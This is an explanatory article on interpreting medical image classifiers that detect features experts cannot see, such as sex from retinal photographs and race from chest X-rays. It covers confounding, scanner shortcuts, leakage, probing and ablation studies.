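# Explaining what a medical image model relies on when experts cannot see the features

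## When an image model detects what experts cannot see

A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It shows the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye; the macula, which gives sharp central vision; and the blood vessels that branch across the surface. Ophthalmologists read these photographs for signs of diabetes, glaucoma and other diseases, but they are not trained to identify a patient's sex from them. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists on this task. The ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 people from outside the field.

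Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex, in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, which appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018. On new patients, the networks separated men from women with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Eye specialists had no ready explanation for the result.

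Other cases followed. For example, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can predict self-reported race from X-rays. A *hidden signal* is information that a model can use but trained experts do not recognise by eye. Explaining one means identifying its *mechanism*, which is the image feature that drives the prediction and the reason that feature is associated with the outcome. You cannot tell the mechanism from a high score. A network that predicts sex from the anatomy of the eye could have the same AUC as one that relies on differences in how clinics photograph men and women, but we would learn nothing about eyes from those differences, and they might be absent at the next clinic.

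### Training and testing an image classifier

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations that turns this grid into an output, such as a score between 0 and 1 for "male". The operations contain adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which start at random values. Each network that Poplin and colleagues used had 22 million of them. The training program takes an image with a recorded answer, its *label*, compares the network's output with that label, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the training set, here about 1.8 million images, until the outputs match the labels well.

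No one tells the network which features to measure. This is the method's strength, but it also makes the model hard to explain, because the developers end up with a function that works and 22 million numbers, none of which has a label like "vessel width".

A function with so many parameters can fit chance details of its training images and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. To guard against this, Poplin and colleagues held back a small part of the training data and stopped training once performance on that part no longer improved. They averaged ten networks and tested the average on 12,026 patients from UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and 999 from EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The table gives the UK Biobank results, except that the result for HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) comes from EyePACS, because only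 EyePACS had recorded it. "Guess" means a coin toss for the AUC rows and predicting the average for every patient in the other rows.

| Predicted from the photograph | Measure | Network | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoking | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | average error, years | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure | average error, mmHg | 11.35 | 14.57 |
| Body mass index | average error | 3.29 | 3.62 |
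| HbA1c | average error, percentage points | 1.39 | 1.67 |

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's. The share of patients classified correctly is a different measure, which depends on the cut-off between the two answers and is often lower. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, built a network for the same task that had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% of its test photographs correctly.

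Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict major cardiovascular events within five years, with an AUC of 0.70. Five routine facts (age, systolic blood pressure, body mass index, sex and smoking) gave 0.72 without the photograph, and adding the network's prediction to them raised the AUC only to 0.73. The test group had 105 events, so the uncertainty is wide. Still, the results fit a less impressive interpretation, in which the network estimated factors such as age and blood pressure from the retina and the risk followed from those.

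*External validation* means testing a model on data from hospitals or populations that played no part in its training. A random split of one dataset does not qualify, because both parts come from the same source. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call it a misnomer to label the two parts independent. By that standard, the retinal result of 0.97 had no external validation. The UK Biobank test group was a fifth of the same cohort, photographed with the same model of camera. The EyePACS test patients came from the same screening service as the training patients, though no individual was in both groups.

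Korot and colleagues trained their network on UK Biobank alone, then tested it on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where its accuracy fell to 78.6%. The network did worse on patients with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. It was right for 69.4% of them and 85.4% of the rest. This is a clue that the network uses the fovea, since damage there may destroy part of the signal, although diseased eyes differ from healthy ones in other ways too. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used a mixed population of hospital patients throughout and reached an AUC of only 0.80. An AUC of 0.97 therefore applies only to one set of networks and the people they were tested on.

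### Not knowing where, what or why

Someone who says that nobody knows how such a network works may mean any of three things.

Experts may not know where in the picture the signal lies. Poplin and colleagues made *heatmaps*, overlays that score each region by its estimated influence on a prediction, and showed three ophthalmologists 100 of them for each risk factor. For body mass index, the doctors marked 99% as non-specific, meaning the highlighting was spread evenly or ran along the circular edge of the image. For sex, they saw the optic disc highlighted in 78% of the maps and the vessels in 71%. The maps for sex seem to show where the signal lies, but they came from smaller, weaker networks trained for the purpose, so they are only indirect evidence about the network with the AUC of 0.97.

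Even when a heatmap reliably locates the region a model relies on, it doesn't show which property of that region matters. A bright patch over the optic disc could reflect the disc's size, shape or colour, or the vessels crossing it. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) criticise heatmaps in general for giving the "where" but leaving out the "what".

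Experts may also be able to see a feature without knowing why it is linked to the outcome. Lang and colleagues examined a network that predicts low haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, from photographs of the outside of the eye. They found that eye make-up was associated with predictions of low haemoglobin. Make-up does not lower haemoglobin, but a likely explanation is that women wear it more often and have lower haemoglobin on average. Studying the network cannot confirm this explanation, because it is a claim about people.

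Removing parts of the image can narrow down which region the model relies on, and altering or measuring one property at a time can show what matters there. Explaining why it matters requires knowledge of physiology or of how the patients and their images got into the dataset.

### Where a hidden signal can come from

When a model detects something experts cannot see, scientists hope the source is biological. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that this ability carried over to other institutions. Anatomy explains this result, because hearts change with age in ways that ultrasound shows, although clinicians do not routinely use the scan to judge a patient's age.

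The imaging process also leaves traces in the picture. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that could identify the clinical centre where a knee X-ray was taken more than 95% of the time. If one centre treats sicker patients, the centre becomes a *confounder*, a variable linked to both the image and the label. A network can then make a correct prediction by recognising the centre, without detecting any disease. Researchers call a confounder, or any other unintended cue, a *shortcut* when a network uses it in place of the feature its makers intended.

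In a more absurd example from the same group, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks that predicted from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They concluded that shortcuts make it very easy to produce predictions that are accurate but senseless. Blocking a known shortcut may not help much. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes Hill as saying that a network prevented from learning one shortcut will learn another that it had previously ignored.

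Images also reflect patterns of medical care and social life. Pneumothorax is air trapped around a lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up on a chest X-ray. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes how networks have used the drain as a stand-in for the disease. Such a network is best at detecting pneumothorax in patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. The make-up in the haemoglobin photographs likewise reflects a social habit that became a medical predictor.

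Finally, the signal may come from an error in the experiment. *Leakage* means that information about the test cases has slipped into training. The EyePACS training set held about seven photographs per patient. If some of one person's photographs had gone into training and others into the test, a network could have matched the individual pattern of vessels and returned the memorised label, without learning any general difference between male and female eyes. Splitting the data by patient prevents this within one dataset, but overlap between datasets is harder to rule out. Korot and colleagues acknowledged that their two British collections, both anonymised, might share some patients.

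A single cue can have more than one source. Lang and colleagues found that underexposure of a chest X-ray was associated with predictions of abnormality. Exposure depends on equipment and technique, but if the sickest patients are more often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, the cue also reflects their care.

### Present, encoded, used

When a network predicts sex from retinal photographs, three claims about a candidate feature such as vessel width are easy to confuse: that vessel width carries information about sex in these photographs, that the network represents vessel width, and that its predictions depend on vessel width. Evidence for one claim does not establish the claims after it.

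The weakest claim is that information is *present* in the images. For vessel width, one can test this by measuring it in many photographs and comparing men with women. For a label such as sex, a classifier that predicts it well on new patients, with leakage ruled out, is enough to show that the images contain something informative. Lang and colleagues follow this rule and explain only classifiers with an AUC above roughly 0.8. A poor score is much weaker evidence that the information is absent. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) tabulates results for sex across studies: 0.97 with 1.8 million training photographs, 0.93 with 174,000, and between 0.60 and 0.75 with a few thousand or fewer. Someone who had seen only the 0.60 might have concluded that retinas contain almost no information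 about sex. Information "in the image" can also come from the border, the blur or the camera's colour cast, none of which is in the eye.

The next question is whether the network *encodes* the feature. As an image passes through a network, each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers. Researchers can freeze the network, collect these numbers for many images, and train a small classifier or regression, called a *probe*, to recover the feature from them. If *h(x)* is the list for image *x*, a linear probe learns weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w · h(x) + b* tracks the vessel width. If the probe works on new images, the network's internal values contain the width in an easily readable form, but this doesn't show whether later layers use it.

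A probe can also detect an attribute through something correlated with it. If the men in a dataset have more disease than the women, a probe can guess sex from a network that encodes only disease. Cajas and colleagues therefore check whether the internal values *E* still contain information about an attribute *A* among images with the same label *Y*. They write this condition as *I(E; A | Y) > 0*, where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

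The claim that a network *uses* a feature is causal, so supporting it takes an intervention. For example, a researcher can change the width of the vessels in the photograph, leave everything else alone, and run the network again. If the output changes, the prediction depends on vessel width. Lang and colleagues do this with generated pictures, altering one visual attribute at a time and counting how often the classifier's output shifts by more than 0.15. Other investigators delete parts of the image or change the network's internal values directly. It is hard to change only the vessel width, because an edit that widens the vessels may also darken the picture, and the network may be responding to the darkness.

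Published work often stops partway up the ladder. One earlier group compared about forty measurements between men's and women's retinas and found several differences. Delavari and colleagues objected in 2023 that the group had chosen those measurements from clinical knowledge, so it remained unclear whether networks use the same features. Even reaching the top rung doesn't settle whether a model should use a feature, as the make-up example shows.

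### The order of an investigation

Investigators do best to start by ruling out the explanations that are easiest to check, such as leakage, scanner artefacts, and known variables like age that could account for the prediction by themselves. They then remove parts of the image, compute and test heatmaps, generate altered images, and examine features inside the network. If a clue holds up under all these tests, they can turn it into a measurement that other people can check on new patients without the network.

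How much explanation is enough depends on who it is for. A developer has to find any shortcuts that will fail at another hospital. A scientist wants to know what property the model detects and why it is predictive, and may then have no further use for the model. Regulators must decide whether to accept good performance that no one can explain, and a clinician needs to know when to distrust the output for a particular patient.

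## Checking for known variables and scanner artefacts

The first checks on a hidden signal do not require looking inside the network. They use the records that come with the images, such as the patient's age and symptoms, the department that ordered the picture and the scanner that took it. An investigator can work through them in this order:

1. Predict the label from the recorded variables alone, without the image. This is a *covariate-only baseline*, a covariate being any recorded variable that might be linked to the label.
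2. Compare the baseline's AUC with the image model's, and measure how much the image adds when a model has both.
3. Test the image model on patients who are alike in a recorded variable. One can split the test set into groups, such as one per scanner (*stratification*), or pair each diseased patient with a similar healthy one (*matching*).
4. Test the model at other hospitals.
5. Test whether a network can identify the scanner or hospital from the image.

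Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues ran checks of this kind on the models that predict race from X-rays. The best-known examples come from models that diagnose disease. Most date from 2018 to 2024 and used older networks, but studies from 2025 and 2026 found the same problem.

### How a scanner can stand in for a disease

Suppose a hospital has two scanners. Scanner A, in the emergency department, scans 80 diseased and 20 healthy patients. Scanner B, in an outpatient clinic, scans 20 diseased and 80 healthy patients. A model that detects only which scanner was used gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low score. We find its AUC by comparing each diseased patient's score with each healthy patient's.

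| Diseased patient from | Healthy patient from | Share of pairs | Higher score goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | the diseased patient |
| A | A | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | neither (tie) |
| B | B | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | neither (tie) |
| B | A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | the healthy patient |

A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. Within either scanner, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50.

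The covariate-only baseline suggests that the model may be relying on the scanner, because the scanner's name alone also gives an AUC of 0.80. But a model that ignored the scanner and detected the disease moderately well might have the same AUC. Stratification is the more informative check because that model would still do well within each scanner. At another hospital, where the sick patients went to scanner B, the scanner-only model would have an AUC of 0.20, far worse than guessing.

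In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Sorting patients by hospital, without using the X-rays, predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

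Their network reached 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815, which is no worse than its results within either of the hospitals that supplied its training data. It scored lower in Indiana than on the pooled images mainly because it could no longer benefit from telling those two hospitals apart. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

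Zech and colleagues then varied the imbalance on purpose. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The imbalance had inflated the pooled score and made the network worse at detecting pneumonia.

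### Matching patients: hip fractures

Confounding can also arise within a single hospital system, where many of the same researchers looked for it with a much longer list of variables. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays, of which 3% showed a fracture. The variables included five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and fourteen about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the order was urgent.

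The image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model using only patient facts reached 0.79, and one using the hospital variables known when the X-ray was taken reached 0.89. Adding the image to those hospital variables did not improve the AUC, but a model using the image and both sets of variables did best, at 0.91.

This made a shortcut plausible. To test for one, Badgeley and colleagues took the 207 fracture images in their test set and chose about as many images without fractures, matching them on more and more variables.

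| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient facts and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues concluded that it had been predicting fractures from the associated variables and not from the broken bone. Matching only on age and sex would not have revealed this.

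The model was deliberately simple. It learned from only 572 fracture images, and the researchers had shrunk each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which may erase a fine crack. They ran the same test on a stronger Australian model, built by Gale and colleagues, which first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept far more detail. Its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching. This test was less strict because fewer variables were available to match on, but it shows that matching does not necessarily lower the AUC of a model that detects the fracture itself.

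A model that relies on patient facts can mislead a doctor even when its scores are accurate. A doctor who knows that the patient fell, and treats the model's score as separate evidence, may count the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient facts as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that had learned how they overlap.

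### When all the cases come from one source

Stratification and matching work only if each scanner or hospital has both diseased and healthy patients. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many training sets did not meet this condition. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed a typical training set. Its 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH.

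In the two-scanner example, this is as if scanner A imaged only diseased patients and scanner B only healthy ones. Recognising the scanner would then give an AUC of 1.00, and nobody could calculate an AUC for either scanner alone. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. Techniques that correct for weaker associations fail when the association is perfect, as Janizek explained to the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington.

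On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Such a drop can also occur without a shortcut, if the new hospital has milder cases or defines the disease differently. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The performance gap remained, as it did when they used simpler networks.

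They then edited X-rays to look for the cue itself. Radiographers place a small marker in the picture to show left or right, and its style differed between the two sources. In one pair of images, moving the marker from a positive X-ray to a negative one multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Unlike a drop in performance alone, this is evidence that the network used the marker.

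Collecting both groups in one region did not solve the problem. Networks that the team trained on the Spanish images also did badly on outside data. The positive Spanish X-rays came from more hospitals than the negative ones, and from a different period. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports the researchers' advice that every participating hospital should supply both positive and negative cases.

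### Recognising a machine and relying on it

Networks can identify the source of an image very accurately. In the hip study, a network could tell which model of scanner had taken an X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. Zech and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified 99.95% of NIH test images as coming from NIH, and another that separated Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out a marker in the corner would not have hidden the source.

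An image can contain this information without a diagnostic model using it, but it is easy to confuse what the image contains with what the model uses. In the hip study, for example, the perfect score was for predicting the scanner from the image, but Cajas and colleagues describe it as scanner identity predicting fractures with perfect accuracy.

The knee X-ray study that "predicted" diet illustrates the same distinction. Hill and colleagues used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science, and a fairly small standard network. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.63 for avoiding refried beans and 0.73 for avoiding beer. The models could also be adapted to predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers caution that a network's ability to learn such a variable "merely establishes potential", since a network trained for another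 task may not use it. Some of the beer result may also come from real anatomy rather than the equipment, because men's and women's knees differ and so do their drinking habits.

Recent work on photoacoustic imaging has measured how networks that can recognise a variable come to rely on it. In this technique, laser pulses cause tissue to give off ultrasound, which shows where blood is and how much oxygen it carries. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, investigated whether networks that diagnose peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, were using the patient's sex as a shortcut. The same group then investigated the role of the scanners.

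Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied calf images of 142 healthy people and 153 patients, taken with two machines of the same commercial model. They first corrected the images for known faults, such as streaks from broken sensors. A network could still tell the machines apart with an AUC of 1.0, or 0.98 from a patch only three millimetres square. The AUC for diagnosing the disease was much lower, at about 0.77. On a scale from 0 to 1, the statistical dependence between the corrected images and the machine was 0.19, compared with 0.10 for the patient's sex and 0.04 for the disease.

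The researchers then trained diagnostic networks on sets of patients in which the link between machine and disease ranged from none to perfect. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. The two-scanner example has a phi of 0.6. With no link, the networks performed similarly on both machines. Some bias was evident at a phi of 0.25, and at 0.5 the share of healthy people they classified correctly differed by 50 percentage points between the machines. With a perfect link, the diagnosis depended entirely on the machine.

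Even the networks trained without a link encoded, in their early layers, which machine had produced the image, but this appeared to have little effect on their diagnoses. Whether the networks used this information depended largely on the make-up of the training set. Bender and colleagues saw the same pattern in a transformer, a newer type of network. However, the two machines were different versions, so the differences between identical machines may be smaller.

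### What the checks miss

Researchers can match only on variables that were recorded, and image collections often record little. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 23 chest X-ray datasets, of which 8.7% reported race or ethnicity. It also cites a review of 151 imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, of which only 5% reported the specifications of the machines used in validation. Even good records can omit important details. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images to discover that Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. A single machine can also change as its sensors wear out. Bender and colleagues point out that if a study scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers a year later, a model can use this wear as a shortcut, although the records show the same scanner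 throughout.

External validation does not expose a shortcut that works at every hospital. Patients X-rayed with portable machines are more likely to have pneumonia, so a network that recognised portable X-rays could do well at one hospital after another. So could a network that used the chest drain as a stand-in for pneumothorax. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not trained on. Some of the performance that remained in Spain may therefore have come from such cues. Good external results are evidence that a cue is present in more than one place, but not that the cue is the disease itself. Investigators can look for shared shortcuts by changing the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers and *RoentMod* does with generated X-rays.

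Matching has the opposite weakness, in that it can remove real signs of disease. Bones thin with age, thin bones break more easily, and the thinning can show on an X-ray. If an investigator matches patients on age, a model that measures bone density will lose part of its score. Matching on urgency can also lower the score. A doctor may mark an X-ray as urgent because the leg looks broken, and the other urgent patients are likely to have injuries too, so the model has to make a harder comparison than it would in an ordinary clinic. The hip study matched on both age and urgency, which may explain some of the fall to 0.52. Even so, a model that could detect the fractures clearly should have kept much of its score, as the Australian one did.

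When experts cannot see a signal, the investigator doesn't know in advance which variables are part of it. Suppose someone matches men and women on blood pressure before testing a network that predicts sex from the retina. If the AUC stays at 0.97, blood pressure does not explain the prediction. If the AUC drops, the network may have been using blood pressure as a stand-in for sex, or it may have been measuring a real difference between male and female blood vessels that varies with blood pressure. The investigator cannot tell which from patient records alone.

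## Removing parts of the image: race in chest X-rays

Investigators have to change the image itself to look for cues that patient records do not cover. In an *ablation*, they remove or degrade part of an image or model and measure how much performance drops. If a network can no longer predict the label from X-rays with the lungs removed, the lungs probably contained information it relied on.

The best-studied example is the prediction of race from chest X-rays. Race here means the category patients report for themselves, which Gichoya and colleagues define as a social, political and legal construct. Most radiologists believe nobody can identify it from a medical image. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists perform at chance, while networks predict race almost perfectly. Researchers dimmed the bones, blurred the images, stripped out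 everything except fine texture, and deleted one region after another, but networks could still predict race.

### Ways to remove information

The simplest ablation is a *mask*, which covers a region with a uniform value such as black to test whether a network can do without that region. In single-patch training, the researcher cuts out one small square, enlarges it to the size of the original image, and trains a network on that square alone to test whether it is enough for the prediction.

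Frequency filtering removes one kind of detail from the whole image. A computer can rebuild any picture by adding wave patterns of light and dark. Broad, low-frequency waves carry gradual changes, such as the outline of the chest and the contrast between the dark lungs and the pale heart. Narrow, high-frequency waves carry sharp edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform, a calculation, finds the strength of each wave and arranges the results in a grid, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

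A *low-pass filter* sets everything outside a central circle of diameter *d* to zero, so the rebuilt image keeps broad shapes but looks blurred. A *high-pass filter* sets everything inside the circle to zero, which leaves faint edges and grain. As *d* grows, the low-pass filter removes less of the image and the high-pass filter removes more.

Reducing the resolution also destroys fine detail. At 4 by 4 pixels, an X-ray consists of sixteen grey values.

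### Testing the same network or training a new one

The researcher can then run the original network on the altered images without retraining it. If its performance drops, it may have been using the missing information. But the altered images are unlike any in the training set, so the network may respond to a black rectangle itself as well as to the loss of what it covers. The drop can therefore exaggerate how much the network relied on that region.

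Alternatively, the researcher can train a new network on altered images and test it on images altered in the same way, so that the black rectangle also appears in the training data. A good score then shows only that the rest of the image contains enough information to predict the label. The original network may never have used that information.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) evaluated heatmaps with a remove-and-retrain test. In every training and test image, they deleted the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest. They then trained a new network on the altered images, measured its accuracy, and repeated the process with randomly chosen pixels. If the heatmap ranks the informative pixels highest, deleting them should lower accuracy more than deleting random ones.

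Retraining has its own weakness, because a mask can add information as well as remove it. If a mask blacks out a patient's lungs, its outline still shows how large they are, and a new network can learn to use that.

Sourget and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied both approaches to chest X-rays from Spain. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the lungs hidden still predicted diagnoses better than chance. Networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs. Results like these are a good reason to look for shortcuts, although some diseases leave signs outside the lungs.

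Both approaches can fail when an image contains the same information in more than one place. Suppose a network's output is min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the strengths of cues in two different regions and both equal 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if a researcher deletes either cue alone. Deleting both reduces the output to 0, but a researcher who removed one region at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

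Retraining a network after removing a cue can hide the original network's dependence on that cue. If the original network's output was *a*, deleting *a* would reduce the output to 0. But a new network trained without *a* could learn to use *b* and perform just as well.

### How well networks predict race

Gichoya and colleagues trained standard networks on chest X-rays from more than 200,000 patients. The images came from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private one from Emory University in Atlanta. The networks classified each patient as Asian, Black or White. For other types of image, the researchers had only enough data to separate Black patients from White patients.

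| Type of image | AUC on the same collection | AUC on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| X-ray of the neck | 0.91 | not tested |
| X-ray of the hand | 0.87 | not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | not tested |

The hand result is the least certain, because that collection had only 691 images. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues found a much lower AUC of 0.66 for chest X-rays, using 1,296 patients from another hospital. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the lower AUC came from how the earlier network was trained, but they could not get the images to check.

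They then looked for an ordinary explanation in the patients' records. Black and White patients differ on average in body build, breast density and rates of some diseases, any of which might show on an image, so the researchers tried to predict race from these facts alone.

| Recorded information | AUC without the image | AUC of the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
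| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 | above 0.95 |

The image networks could still identify race when patients were grouped by body mass index, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 within the groups. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the AUCs were 0.91 to 0.95.

The researchers also considered whether networks might be detecting the accumulated effects of discrimination and stress on health. If so, race should be easier to predict in older patients, but they found no appreciable difference between age groups.

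When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on patients with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, which is harder to reconcile with the other results. Balancing the diseases may have left far fewer images to learn from, which would by itself lower the score. Disease may also contribute more than the other tests suggest.

These checks show that the recorded variables cannot account for the result by themselves, but they do not rule out everything the variables stand for. For example, two people with the same body mass index can carry their fat and muscle in different places, and a chest X-ray shows some of that difference.

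### Removing bone, detail and regions

Bone density was an obvious candidate for what the networks relied on, because there is evidence that Black Americans have denser bones on average than White Americans. Gichoya and colleagues reduced every pixel brighter than 60% of the maximum to that level and trained new networks on the clipped images. The AUC for identifying Black patients was still 0.960 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert, so networks can predict race without the brightest pixels. But clipping leaves the outlines of the ribs, and the researchers could not check how much bone remained visible.

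Filtering the images gave more surprising results. With a low-pass filter, performance stayed high until the diameter fell to about 10, when the images were extremely blurred. With a high-pass filter, it stayed high until the diameter rose to about 100, when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

In *Reading Race*, a preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) also filtered the images by frequency band. A network given only the band between diameters 50 and 75 identified White patients with an AUC of 0.87, and one given everything except the band from 10 to 150 still reached 0.82. Broad shapes and fine texture can therefore each be enough to predict race fairly well.

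Resolution mattered more. The AUC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels or higher, but according to the preprint it fell to about 0.78 at 32 by 32 and to between 0.63 and 0.66 at 4 by 4. Even the sixteen grey values in a 4 by 4 image contain some information about race, although an AUC of 0.63 is far below 0.98.

To look for a particular location, the researchers divided each MIMIC-CXR image into nine equal squares. They first blacked out one square at a time and trained a new network on the rest. Whichever square they removed, the preprint gives an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 for separating White patients from the others. They then trained networks on one square alone, with these results:

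| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Centre | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

No single square was necessary, and most were informative by themselves. The squares are redundant in the same way as the inputs in the min(1, *a* + *b*) example, with nine regions instead of two. These results also make some simple shortcuts unlikely. For example, a marker in the corner of the X-ray cannot explain an AUC of 0.82 from the central square. The published paper describes the performance from one square as almost identical to that from the whole image in most cases, but the preprint's figures support this only for the top row.

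All these results come from newly trained networks, so they show where information about race is present. For some other ablations, the researchers ran a fixed network on altered images:

| Change to the test images | AUC of the fixed network |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Hiding the area that a heatmap marked as important | 0.67 or higher |
| Hiding the lungs | 0.85 to 0.87 |
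| Hiding everything except the lungs | 0.68 to 0.74 |

The lung figures come from the preprint, where the same network had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 on whole images. The network seems to have relied more on the area outside the lungs than on the lungs, and most on the two together.

Blurring is harder to interpret. It made the fixed network perform much worse, yet networks trained on low-pass filtered images, which are also blurred, did well. The fixed network probably did worse partly because blurred images were unfamiliar to it, though the two kinds of blur were not matched in strength.

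Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate the signal in any region or frequency band. They doubted that it came from the imaging process, partly because networks trained on images from a single hospital or one type of equipment still predicted race well. They also noted that patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were X-rayed in the same places by the same processes, presumably regardless of race.

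However, a signal that appears in every square could come from a single property of the whole image, such as its contrast, rather than from many separate cues. Such a property would survive the loss of any one square. Later researchers tested properties of this kind.

### Explanations proposed since 2022

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded the spatial structure of 298,827 X-rays, keeping only a count of how many pixels in each image had each grey value. From these counts alone, their best model separated Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77.

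Some of the information is therefore in the overall mix of light and dark. A single average is not enough, because Gichoya and colleagues had found that the average brightness of different tissues gave an AUC of 0.50. The counts may partly reflect body build, since a larger body fills more of the picture and absorbs more of the beam. They may also reflect how staff set the machine.

To reduce these influences, Burns and colleagues restricted one test to male inpatients aged 60 to 80 who had been X-rayed on the same model of machine, at the same voltage and within a narrow range of exposure. The AUC from the counts was between 0.64 and 0.69. The exact numbers deserve little weight because some of the other controlled results were erratic, including one of 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

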